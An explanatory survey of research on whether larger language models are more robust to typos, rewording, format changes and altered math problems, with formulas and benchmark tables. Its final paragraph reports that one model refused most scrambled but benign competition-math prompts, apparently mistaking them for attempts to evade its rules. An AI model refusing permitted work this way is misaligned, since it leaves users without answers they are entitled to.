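# How robustness, stability and causal understanding in large AI models relate to scale

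## What do robustness, stability, causal understanding and scale mean?

Large AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers on large amounts of text, images or other data, and developers have made the models more accurate largely by making them bigger and training them for longer. A model that is usually right can still fail unexpectedly. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tested 18 language models on 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and then on the same problems with only the names of the quantities changed. In a 1938 problem about a buoy, for example, the volume V became "surfacearea" in one version and "mnbvcxza" in another. The median model failed 40% of the problems it had solved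 under their original names.

Overall accuracy fell by much less, typically a few points. A model that fails many problems it had solved but keeps nearly the same score must also have solved some it first got wrong. So part of the 40% probably has little to do with names, because each model answered each version only once, and a second attempt at the unchanged problem would sometimes have given a different result. Sensitivity to an irrelevant change is a lack of robustness, while variation between attempts at an unchanged problem is a lack of stability. A single accuracy figure doesn't reveal either one, and measuring them doesn't establish whether a model understands cause and effect.

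### Robustness and stability

Capability here means how often a model is right. Researchers usually measure it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Robustness is how well performance holds when the input or the conditions change but the right behaviour does not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The agent correctly books a flight to New York when one person asks for one "departing Friday morning", but books the wrong date when a colleague asks for the same flight "leaving on Friday AM".

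The change can be an accident of typing or phrasing. It can also be a distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, or an adversarial attack, where someone searches for an input that makes the model fail. When researchers change an input on purpose to test a model, they call the change a perturbation, and they need a rule for which perturbations count as harmless. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. Typos, extra spaces and paraphrases can all pass. Because a typo in the wrong place can make a question unanswerable, Romanou and colleagues had a sample of the altered questions judged, and 99.8% of them kept all the crucial information.

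There is more than one way to score robustness. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the altered tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. Subtracting one accuracy from the other is also common, and the two methods can rank models differently. Suppose typos in the questions lower a small model's accuracy from 40% to 34% and a large model's from 90% to 82%. The large model lost more points (8 against 6) but kept a larger share of its original accuracy (91% against 85%). Its error rate also nearly doubled, from 10% to 18%, while the small model's grew by a tenth, from 60% to 66%. Which model is more robust depends on which of these measures matters to the reader.

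Researchers can also judge the robustness of one answer at a time. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition's rule for doing this, which covers only problems that a model reliably solves in their original form. The answer counts as robust if no type of rewriting lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as "spurious" if some type lowers it by 25 or more. One type of rewriting adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, which changes the right response to "there is no solution", so it tests something slightly different from robustness in the sense used here.

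Stability, which some papers call consistency, is the extent to which a model gives the same result each time it runs the same task. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's customer service agent that gets the same refund request five times and approves it three times. Their stability score for a single task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Three successes in five runs give $(1.2-1)^2 = 0.04$, close to the minimum of 0. An agent that always succeeds gets the maximum score of 1, and so does an agent that always fails.

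That last case distinguishes stability from capability. An agent with 60% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 60% of tasks, in which case its owner can identify the other 40% and give them to a person. Or it might have a 60% chance of succeeding on every task. If attempts are independent, this second agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so it will score very well on a test that counts the best of several attempts, but it has only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five.

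### Causal understanding

Causal understanding is knowing what affects what, and therefore what would happen if something changed. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so someone who has only watched the needle and the sky can forecast rain quite well. Someone with causal understanding also knows that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. A causal model is a description of what affects what that is detailed enough to be used to predict the results of interventions.

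Causal understanding is harder to test than robustness or stability, which need only a task and a way to vary or repeat it. A correct answer about barometers may come from a causal model of the weather or from training text about barometers, and the answer looks the same either way. Researchers therefore write questions at different depths, often following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels (what goes with what, what happens if one acts, and what would have happened otherwise), or test models on invented systems that no training text describes.

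### Scale and the basic scaling law

"Scale" can refer to several quantities, including the number of parameters, the amount of training data and training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training data for language models is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter for each token of training, with two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. By that estimate, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one pass over 23 billion tokens, the upper ends of the ranges studied in the paper, takes about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

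Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists the usual ways to use more of it on a question: writing out longer reasoning, sampling several answers, searching through partial solutions, and checking candidate answers. A small model that reasons at length can beat a larger one that answers at once, mainly on hard problems whose solutions are easy to check. Extra samples help only if they differ and the system can identify the correct one.

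These quantities used to rise more or less together, but they do so less now. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, it took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since come to rely heavily on later stages, including training on reasoning tasks and on synthetic data, so a model's pretraining compute is now a weaker guide to its capability.

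The best-known regularity concerns pretraining. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts: the lower the probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that, with enough data and training, loss $L$ falls with the number of parameters $N$ as

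$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.076.$$

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. The gain is dependable but small, and at that rate halving the loss takes roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. The loss also falls as a power law in data and in training compute, with exponents of about 0.095 and 0.050.

The law predicts average error on text much like the training text. It has no term for whether an answer holds up when the question contains a typo, stays the same from one day to the next or rests on a causal model. Zhao points out that laws of this kind summarise averages and may miss rare failures, adversarial attacks and distribution shift. However, Kaplan and colleagues also measured loss on books, Wikipedia and other text from outside the training collection. This loss was higher than the loss on the training distribution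 by a roughly constant amount, and both fell together as the models grew, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar text. But Wikipedia is only a mild change for a model trained on web pages, and an average over many tokens can improve while particular answers stay fragile.

Loss does not reliably predict even ordinary accuracy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close linear fit between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. Pretraining loss also cannot reflect any effect on robustness or stability from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and harmless assistants.

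### Three kinds of comparison

To find out how the three properties relate to scale, researchers compare models, and they do so in three ways.

Researchers can compare sizes within one model family, a set of models from one developer that are built and trained in much the same way. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia family, whose models share a similar architecture and the same training data and procedure. This kind of comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of size, though chance differences between training runs can still obscure it.

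Researchers can compare many models from different developers, as Hao and colleagues did with 18. This shows whether more capable models tend to be more robust, but not whether size is the reason, since developers also differ in data and methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) partly addresses this problem. Across about 100 public models, a few underlying capability scores accounted for performance on many tasks, and model families differed in how efficiently they turned training compute into those capabilities. Researchers can then plot robustness against capability instead of raw size.

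Researchers can also compare successive models over time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months. Older and newer models have often been tested on different benchmarks, a problem that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses with a statistical method for placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Comparisons over time show whether the products people use are getting better, which is what matters for many purposes. But they reveal little about why, because too much changes at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that greater inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

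### Two expectations

Robustness and causal understanding may come with general capability. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. His argument is about intelligence in general, but it extends easily to robustness and causal understanding. Real text is full of misspellings and of the same thought in different words, so a model that predicts it well has to recognize the same meaning in different forms. Real text also records what happened after people acted, and a model with some grasp of causes should predict those passages better. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from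 2022 through 2025. If the argument is right, this fall should already have improved the models' robustness and causal understanding.

This expectation also has a purely arithmetical version, in which a model that is always right is automatically stable and robust to any change it could meet. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that it holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can fail in quite different ways.

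The other expectation is that larger models fit surface patterns better without becoming more robust or understanding causes any better. On this view, they learn shortcuts, which are superficial patterns that predict the right answers in a test without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. A model with more parameters and more data can learn more shortcuts and memorise more test questions that have leaked into its training text. Hao and colleagues point out that a high score in mathematics may come from sound proofs, remembered solutions or surface cues. Romanou and colleagues caution that part of the progress on benchmarks in general may be adaptation to how benchmarks format questions. They also say that the belief that scale removes such fragility is common but weakly tested, because most perturbation studies have used smaller models whose parameters are public.

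Both expectations predict that scores on an unaltered benchmark will rise as models grow, but their predictions differ when the questions are changed. If robustness comes with capability, the gap between original and altered scores should shrink with scale, and by more than it would just because both scores are nearing 100%. If larger models are mainly better at surface patterns, the original score should rise while the altered score lags behind. Scale may not affect every property in the same way. A larger refund agent might handle any phrasing of a request but still approve it only three times in five when the same request is repeated.

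## Do larger models cope better with typos, rewording and changed formats?

Within a model family, larger models usually lose less accuracy to typos, stray spaces and similar noise. The benefit is modest, and less dependable for rewording or format changes. Most of the evidence comes from altering the questions in an existing benchmark, checking that the right answers still hold, and comparing a model's accuracy on the two versions.

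Even a small change can fail that check. Romanou and colleagues reviewed the altered questions in Brittlebench and found that splitting up a phrase such as "greater than" could change a question's logic, and that deleting "of" or "to" could make the relation between two quantities unclear. Such failures were rare in their test, but the evidence on rewording raises similar doubts about whether a change is harmless.

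### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, mainly at Meta, sort the changes in the October 2026 version of Brittlebench into four groups. Word-level changes are typos, extra spaces, missing function words such as "the", and words split in two or run together. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Augmentation adds material to the question, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal. For paraphrasing, another model, GPT-4o, rewrites the question. Some of the changes are heavy. The typo setting, for example, gives every word a 50% chance of a typo.

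They applied these changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), graduate-level science (GPQA), mathematics (MathQA), logic (LogiQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

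| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
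| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters halved the average drop. Most of that improvement was on padding and augmentation. Putting quotation marks around the prompt cut the 8B model's accuracy to 22%, about chance level, and to 11% when the prompt also contained worked examples. A model can score far below chance only if it often gives no usable answer, and the scoring counted an answer only if the model put a single letter inside a special marker. So part of the larger Llama's gain probably came from following the answer instructions more reliably in strangely formatted prompts, and its understanding of the questions may have improved less than the table suggests.

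The Qwen3 family doesn't follow a steady trend, because its 8B model lost more on average than its 4B model. Quotation marks account for this too. They lowered the 8B model's score by 16.5 points, while line breaks lowered it by 1.6 and padding with spaces didn't lower it at all. For word-level changes alone, the losses fell steadily with size, from 9.3 to 8.5 to 7.5 points. But this trend depends on the set-up. When the prompt included worked examples, typos lowered the 32B model's score by 18.3 points, about twice the drop for either smaller model.

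These differences between sizes are also uncertain, since they rest on six benchmarks. The 95% interval for the word-level drop is 5.0 to 17.5 points for Qwen3 4B and 3.2 to 15.6 points for Qwen3 32B. The difference between two models may be more certain than these intervals suggest, because all the models were tested on the same benchmarks, but Romanou and colleagues give no interval for that difference.

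Factors other than size also affect how well models cope with these changes. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but the later model lost less performance to padding and much less to augmentation. Qwen3 4B lost less on average than Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than seventeen times its size. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

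The two commercial models were still sensitive to noise. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to irregular runs of spaces and more than 4 to typos. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typos, nearly as much as the smallest Llama, but it ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. It might do better with its usual settings, though it is hard to say how much. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average loss from a few of the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

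Large models can also fail by copying errors from the prompt into their answers. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models reproduced the broken words in their code, for example writing "i nt" for "int", so the programs no longer ran, though their logic was often intact. The drop probably reflects how literally the models treat their prompts more than whether they understood the problem. The comparison included no small model, so it can't show an effect of size.

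### Hard questions and sensitive questions

A model's results vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and some questions the model answers correctly in one version and wrongly in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these shares over all $n$ questions. Because every answer is simply right or wrong, the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and it splits into two terms:

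$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The first term on the right is the variance in average score across questions, which reflects difficulty. The second is the average variance in score across versions of the same question, which reflects sensitivity to the prompt. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

Suppose a model answers four versions of each of two questions. It gets the first question right every time and the second right twice. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.0625. The variance among versions is 0 for the first question and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the second, for an average of 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, so the brittleness score is $0.125/0.1875$, or 67%.

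Now suppose a larger model gets the second question right three times out of four. It is more accurate, and its answers vary less between versions, since the second term falls to about 0.094. But its brittleness score rises to 86%, because the gap in difficulty between the two questions has shrunk by a larger proportion.

This makes the score a poor way to compare models of different sizes. Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, large and small, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues correctly conclude that prompt sensitivity persists across scales, but a similar share of the variance doesn't mean that the same number of answers changed.

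The share also includes some random variation because, as in the Putnam test, each model answered each version only once. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the second term as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

### Typos, missing accents and unusual tokens

In tests with lighter, more realistic noise, models lose less accuracy and the benefit of size is clearer. For *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made 4,200 sets of French questions, each containing an original and two altered versions. They left out apostrophes, removed accents or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. The stronger version changed about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for the other two. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3 8B, 1.3 for the 14B and 0.7 for the 32B. In the Gemma 3 family it fell by 1.3 points at 4B, 1.2 at 12B and 0.6 at 27B. Larger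 models lost less in both families, although only the losses of the two smaller Qwen models are statistically distinguishable from zero.

Yu and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to the right answer, using a penalty that rises as that probability falls. Larger models did not consistently do better on this measure. The altered text raised the penalty by 0.027, 0.018 and 0.023 in the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and by 0.007, 0.017 and 0.024 in the three Gemma models. Among the Gemma models, the largest kept its accuracy best but had the biggest increase in penalty.

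Right answers became wrong mostly on questions where the model's top two options had been nearly tied to begin with. A larger model may have fewer near-ties, so a disturbance of the same size changes fewer of its answers. That would explain how its accuracy can be more robust even though typos disturb it as much as they disturb a smaller model.

The benefit of size is less consistent across more languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages and tested models on reading, knowledge, mathematics and translation. With typos in 10% of the words, Gemma 3 lost 9.9% of its original score at 1B, 5.7% at 4B and 3.7% at 12B. Losses also shrank with size in the OLMo family. But Qwen3 lost 5.7% at both its smallest and largest sizes, 1.7B and 8B, and 8.2%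 at 4B.

Researchers can also change a language model's input without changing the text. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and it always splits a given text in the same way. Other splits are possible. For example, "time" is normally one token, but it could also be split into "ti" and "me". Models see almost only the standard split in training, so an unusual one tests whether their responses depend on how the text is split.

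Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave models text in 27 languages that had been split into tokens in randomly chosen ways. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 lost 21% of its accuracy at 4B, 20% at 8B and 16% at 14B. On MLQA, a reading test, the losses were 15%, 12% and 11%. The MGSM result is unusually clear evidence for an effect of size, because all three models scored between 44% and 46% with the standard split, so higher starting scores don't explain the larger models' smaller losses.

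The study also included multiple-choice tests, but the 4B model's results on them are unusable because it often ignored the instructions and scored higher with the unusual splits. From 8B to 14B, the multiple-choice losses fell by little more than a point. The differences between model families were larger, even at about the same size. Averaged over six tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost 24% of its accuracy and Qwen3 8B lost 11%.

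### Rewording

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about size in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models, from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: MMLU; SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage; and AMEGA, where it writes free answers to clinical questions. A language model made two altered versions of each benchmark, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with the same words but rearranged sentences, for example from active to passive. Synonyms lowered the models' MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, and rearranged sentences lowered them by 1.6.

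Kostić and colleagues then compared the logarithm of each model's size with how much its score dropped when synonyms replaced the original words. On MMLU the correlation was 0.84, so larger models tended to lose more. On SQuAD it was −0.47 and on AMEGA −0.67, so larger models tended to lose less. The researchers conclude that the effect of scale depends on the task and that greater size can even make models more fragile.

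These correlations are based on only 17 of the 23 models, because OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of the other six. Kostić and colleagues report no significance tests for the correlations, but with 17 models a correlation of −0.47 has a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The other two correlations would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the models were independent, but they are not fully independent because most belong to a few families.

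A floor effect accounts for much of the reversal. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions and the smallest Gemma model scored 13.3%, so neither had any real accuracy to lose, and synonyms barely lowered their scores. The nine models with 12 billion parameters or more all lost between 8.4 and 9.7 points, with no clear trend by size. SQuAD and AMEGA have no such floor. On AMEGA, the smallest Gemma model scored 15.7 out of 50 and lost 4.0 points, while the 27B Gemma model lost 1.2.

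The MMLU pattern changes when each loss is measured as a share of the model's accuracy above guessing. Gemma 3 lost a nearly constant share, at 20% for 1B, 18% for 4B, 19% for 12B and 18% for 27B. Qwen3 lost 24% at 4B and 16% at both 30B and 235B. Llama models lost 21% at 3B and 8B, and 17% at 70B. The correlation of 0.84 mostly reflects that larger models had more accuracy to lose, so it is weak evidence that size makes them more fragile.

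The synonyms raise another doubt, because some of them replace technical terms. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory. The altered version changed it to "Ladder of necessities" and changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who knows the theory can still work out the answer, but the question no longer tests whether they recognise its name. Replacing a technical term removes information, which hurts a model that knew the term more than one that was guessing.

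This probably explains why Kostić and colleagues found rewording so much more harmful than Romanou and colleagues did. In Brittlebench, no open model lost more than about a point from paraphrasing, and Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 3 points higher on the paraphrased questions. Human raters gave about 98% of the paraphrases one of the top two marks out of five. Romanou and colleagues also note that GPT-4o may have made some questions easier by paraphrasing them in more standard language. GPT-5, however, lost 5.7 points on paraphrases that hardly affected the other models.

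In tests of search systems, how much model size helped depended on how the query was changed. A dense retriever turns a query and a collection of documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) altered search queries and measured how far the quality of the top ten results fell. Among Qwen3 retrievers, a single misspelled word in queries from the NQ set reduced result quality by 17.4% for the 0.6B model and 10.1% for the 8B model. Size also helped clearly when the researchers replaced a word with a synonym or removed function words. It helped less, and less consistently, when they swapped two words or paraphrased the whole query.

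Size helped with synonyms, but replacing one word still lowered the quality of every retriever in the study by 22% to 27% on MS MARCO, a set of short web queries. Some of the replacements were poor, such as changing "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". Short queries also leave little other information to rely on. Paraphrasing lowered quality by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average nearly eighteen. Li and colleagues suggest query length as a partial explanation, which would apply to models of any size.

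A large model can lose little on average and still do badly on some wordings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older result by Cao and colleagues on Llama 2's chat models. Across rewordings of the same requests, the spread of scores rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B, even as the average score improved. The 70B model's scores on its best and worst wordings were 45 points apart. This result shows that scale alone did not prevent the problem in Llama 2, which dates from 2023. It is a poor guide to how large the problem is today, because the newer Llama models in Brittlebench were far less sensitive to paraphrase.

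These studies indicate that larger models cope better with misspellings, missing accents and unusual token boundaries, though even the largest models tested lose accuracy when the noise is heavy. For padding and other format changes, the model family and its training matter at least as much as size. Good paraphrases of full questions do little harm to most current models of any size, which leaves little for scale to improve. Large models still perform substantially worse when a precise term is replaced or a very short query is reworded, partly because such changes often remove useful information.

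One likely reason larger models cope better with misspellings is that training text contains so many ordinary mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of error, each in 10% of the words in mathematics problems. Gemma 3 4B solved 54% of the problems with errors that follow the keyboard layout, 53% with errors from Wikipedia's edit history and 47% with errors made without regard to the keyboard. If familiarity is the cause, a larger model trained on more text should cope best with common mistakes, and its advantage should be less certain with unfamiliar ones.

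## Does a larger model's reasoning hold when the problem is altered?

When researchers change a problem's content rather than just its spelling or wording, by putting in new numbers, adding an irrelevant fact or planting a mistake in a half-finished solution, larger models usually cope better than smaller ones. The advantage is clearest when they have to notice a mistake and correct it. There is much less evidence that size helps with questions that have no valid answer, and some strong models still calculate an answer to them.

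### School problems with new names and numbers

The debate about altered problems started with school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting problems.

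One template is about how long it takes to prepare food. In one version, Sophia peels 6 onions a minute, sautés 30 in 10 minutes and has 90 to prepare. Peeling takes 90/6 = 15 minutes and sautéing takes (90/30) × 10 = 30, so the answer is 45 minutes. In another version, Claire peels 15 shrimps a minute, sautés 45 in 19 minutes and has 180 to prepare, so she needs 12 + 4 × 19 = 88 minutes. Both versions require the same reasoning, but the arithmetic in the second is a little harder.

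Most models did worse on the new versions. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the 100 original problems than the centre of their range of scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems may have leaked into the other models' training data.

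Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the longest adds a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell faster as the clauses accumulated, which they take as a sign that the models do not reason formally. This evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, an extra clause does not always add exactly one step.

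Accuracy fell most when a fact was added that looks relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since the small ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Every model lost accuracy on problems like this, and Phi-3-mini lost over 65%. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra fact.

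Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably match questions to solutions seen in training rather than reason formally. A milder explanation is that a model trained on school problems may have learned to use every number it finds, because those problems rarely include irrelevant numbers.

### How much of the drop holds up

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the 25 models, all with public parameters and between 2 and 27 billion of them. They wanted to know whether each model's drop was larger than chance would produce, given that its original score came from only 100 problems. For each model they fitted the equation

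$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = a + bV + u_q,$$

where $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ is higher the easier problem $q$ is. The original and its 50 versions share the same $u_q$, so the equation does not treat 50 variants of one easy problem as 50 separate pieces of evidence. A negative $b$ means that the model does worse on new versions. To see whether $b$ could be negative by luck, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, and fitted the equation again. They did this 2,000 times. If $b$ comes out negative almost every time, the drop doesn't depend on a few odd problems.

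By this test, the drop was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. About one of the 20 would show a significant drop by chance alone, and after a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still had a significant drop.

The new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in their range. Długosz and colleagues measured the arithmetic load of a problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The total is 5.2 for Sophia's 6, 30, 10 and 90, and 6.4 for Claire's 15, 45, 19 and 180. When they added this load to the equation, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant. The clearest case is phi-2, which solved 60% of the originals and 40% of the new versions when it did the arithmetic itself. When it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer,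 it solved 63% and 67% respectively. It could evidently set up the new problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. But every model answered the same 100 original problems, so if those happen to be slightly easier than the new versions, for instance because their numbers are smaller, nearly every model will show a drop. The evidence is consistent with a small general effect that comes partly from arithmetic, but it is too weak to show that the models only match patterns.

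The Gemma 2 models trained to follow instructions show no benefit from size either. When the problems were altered, their scores fell by 0.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 3.4 at 9 billion and 2.4 at 27 billion, and none of these drops is significant.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant facts, but Golsefid (2026) did, in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, by adding irrelevant sentences to the same 100 problems. On a score that weights heavier changes more, OpenAI's o4-mini got 97%, compared with 98% on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. The small phi4-mini did no worse than on the originals, though it had solved only 72% of those. Two stronger models had therefore largely overcome the weakness that stood out in 2024, though Golsefid's sentences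 may lead less directly to a wrong calculation than the kiwi problem does.

### Searching for the hardest versions

Random versions of a problem can make a model look more robust than it is, because most of them are easy. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, built a search for the hard ones. They first recorded a model's internal activity while it correctly solved 200 versions of a template. For a new version they averaged the activity over the model's answer into a list of numbers $h$ and computed

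$$d = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the correct solutions and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A large $d$ means that the model is working in an unusual way for that template. This turned out to be a good warning sign. If one takes a wrong and a right answer from Llama 3.1 8B at random, the wrong one has the larger $d$ about 80% of the time. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 versions with the largest $d$, and repeats this for 15 rounds.

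On the versions that the search explored, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell 17.6% compared with the original problems, against 9.7% on random versions. Qwen2.5 72B's fell 9.0%, against 2.2% on random versions, so a test with random numbers would have missed most of this drop. Within a family, larger models lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B lost 11.9%, more than the 72B model, while Llama 3.1 70B, the most robust model in the study, lost 2.3%. Still, Qwen2.5 72B lost about four times as much as Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly the same size.

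Even Llama 3.1 70B solved only 42% of the problem versions in its hardest 5%, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 11% in its own hardest 5%. An ordinary user would seldom meet these worst cases. The search can also select awkward numbers, so some of the failures may again be arithmetic errors.

Training can reduce the problem without making the model larger. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on versions it had got wrong, then tested it on templates not used in that training. Accuracy rose from 69% to 73% after training on the easiest third of those versions, and to 83% with the hardest third.

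### Competition problems in scrambled text

School arithmetic is now easy for the best models, so newer tests use harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They altered the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes are mild, such as putting "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Others reverse the order of the words, write the text back and forth across a grid, or mix two problems together letter by letter. Except for the double negations, the prompt explains how to undo the change, so a person with pen and paper could recover the original problem.

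GPT-5.4 lost 3% of accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Some reasoning models with public parameters lost much more, with Qwen3-30B losing 47% and Nvidia's Nemotron 7B losing 53%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it mistake such text for an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

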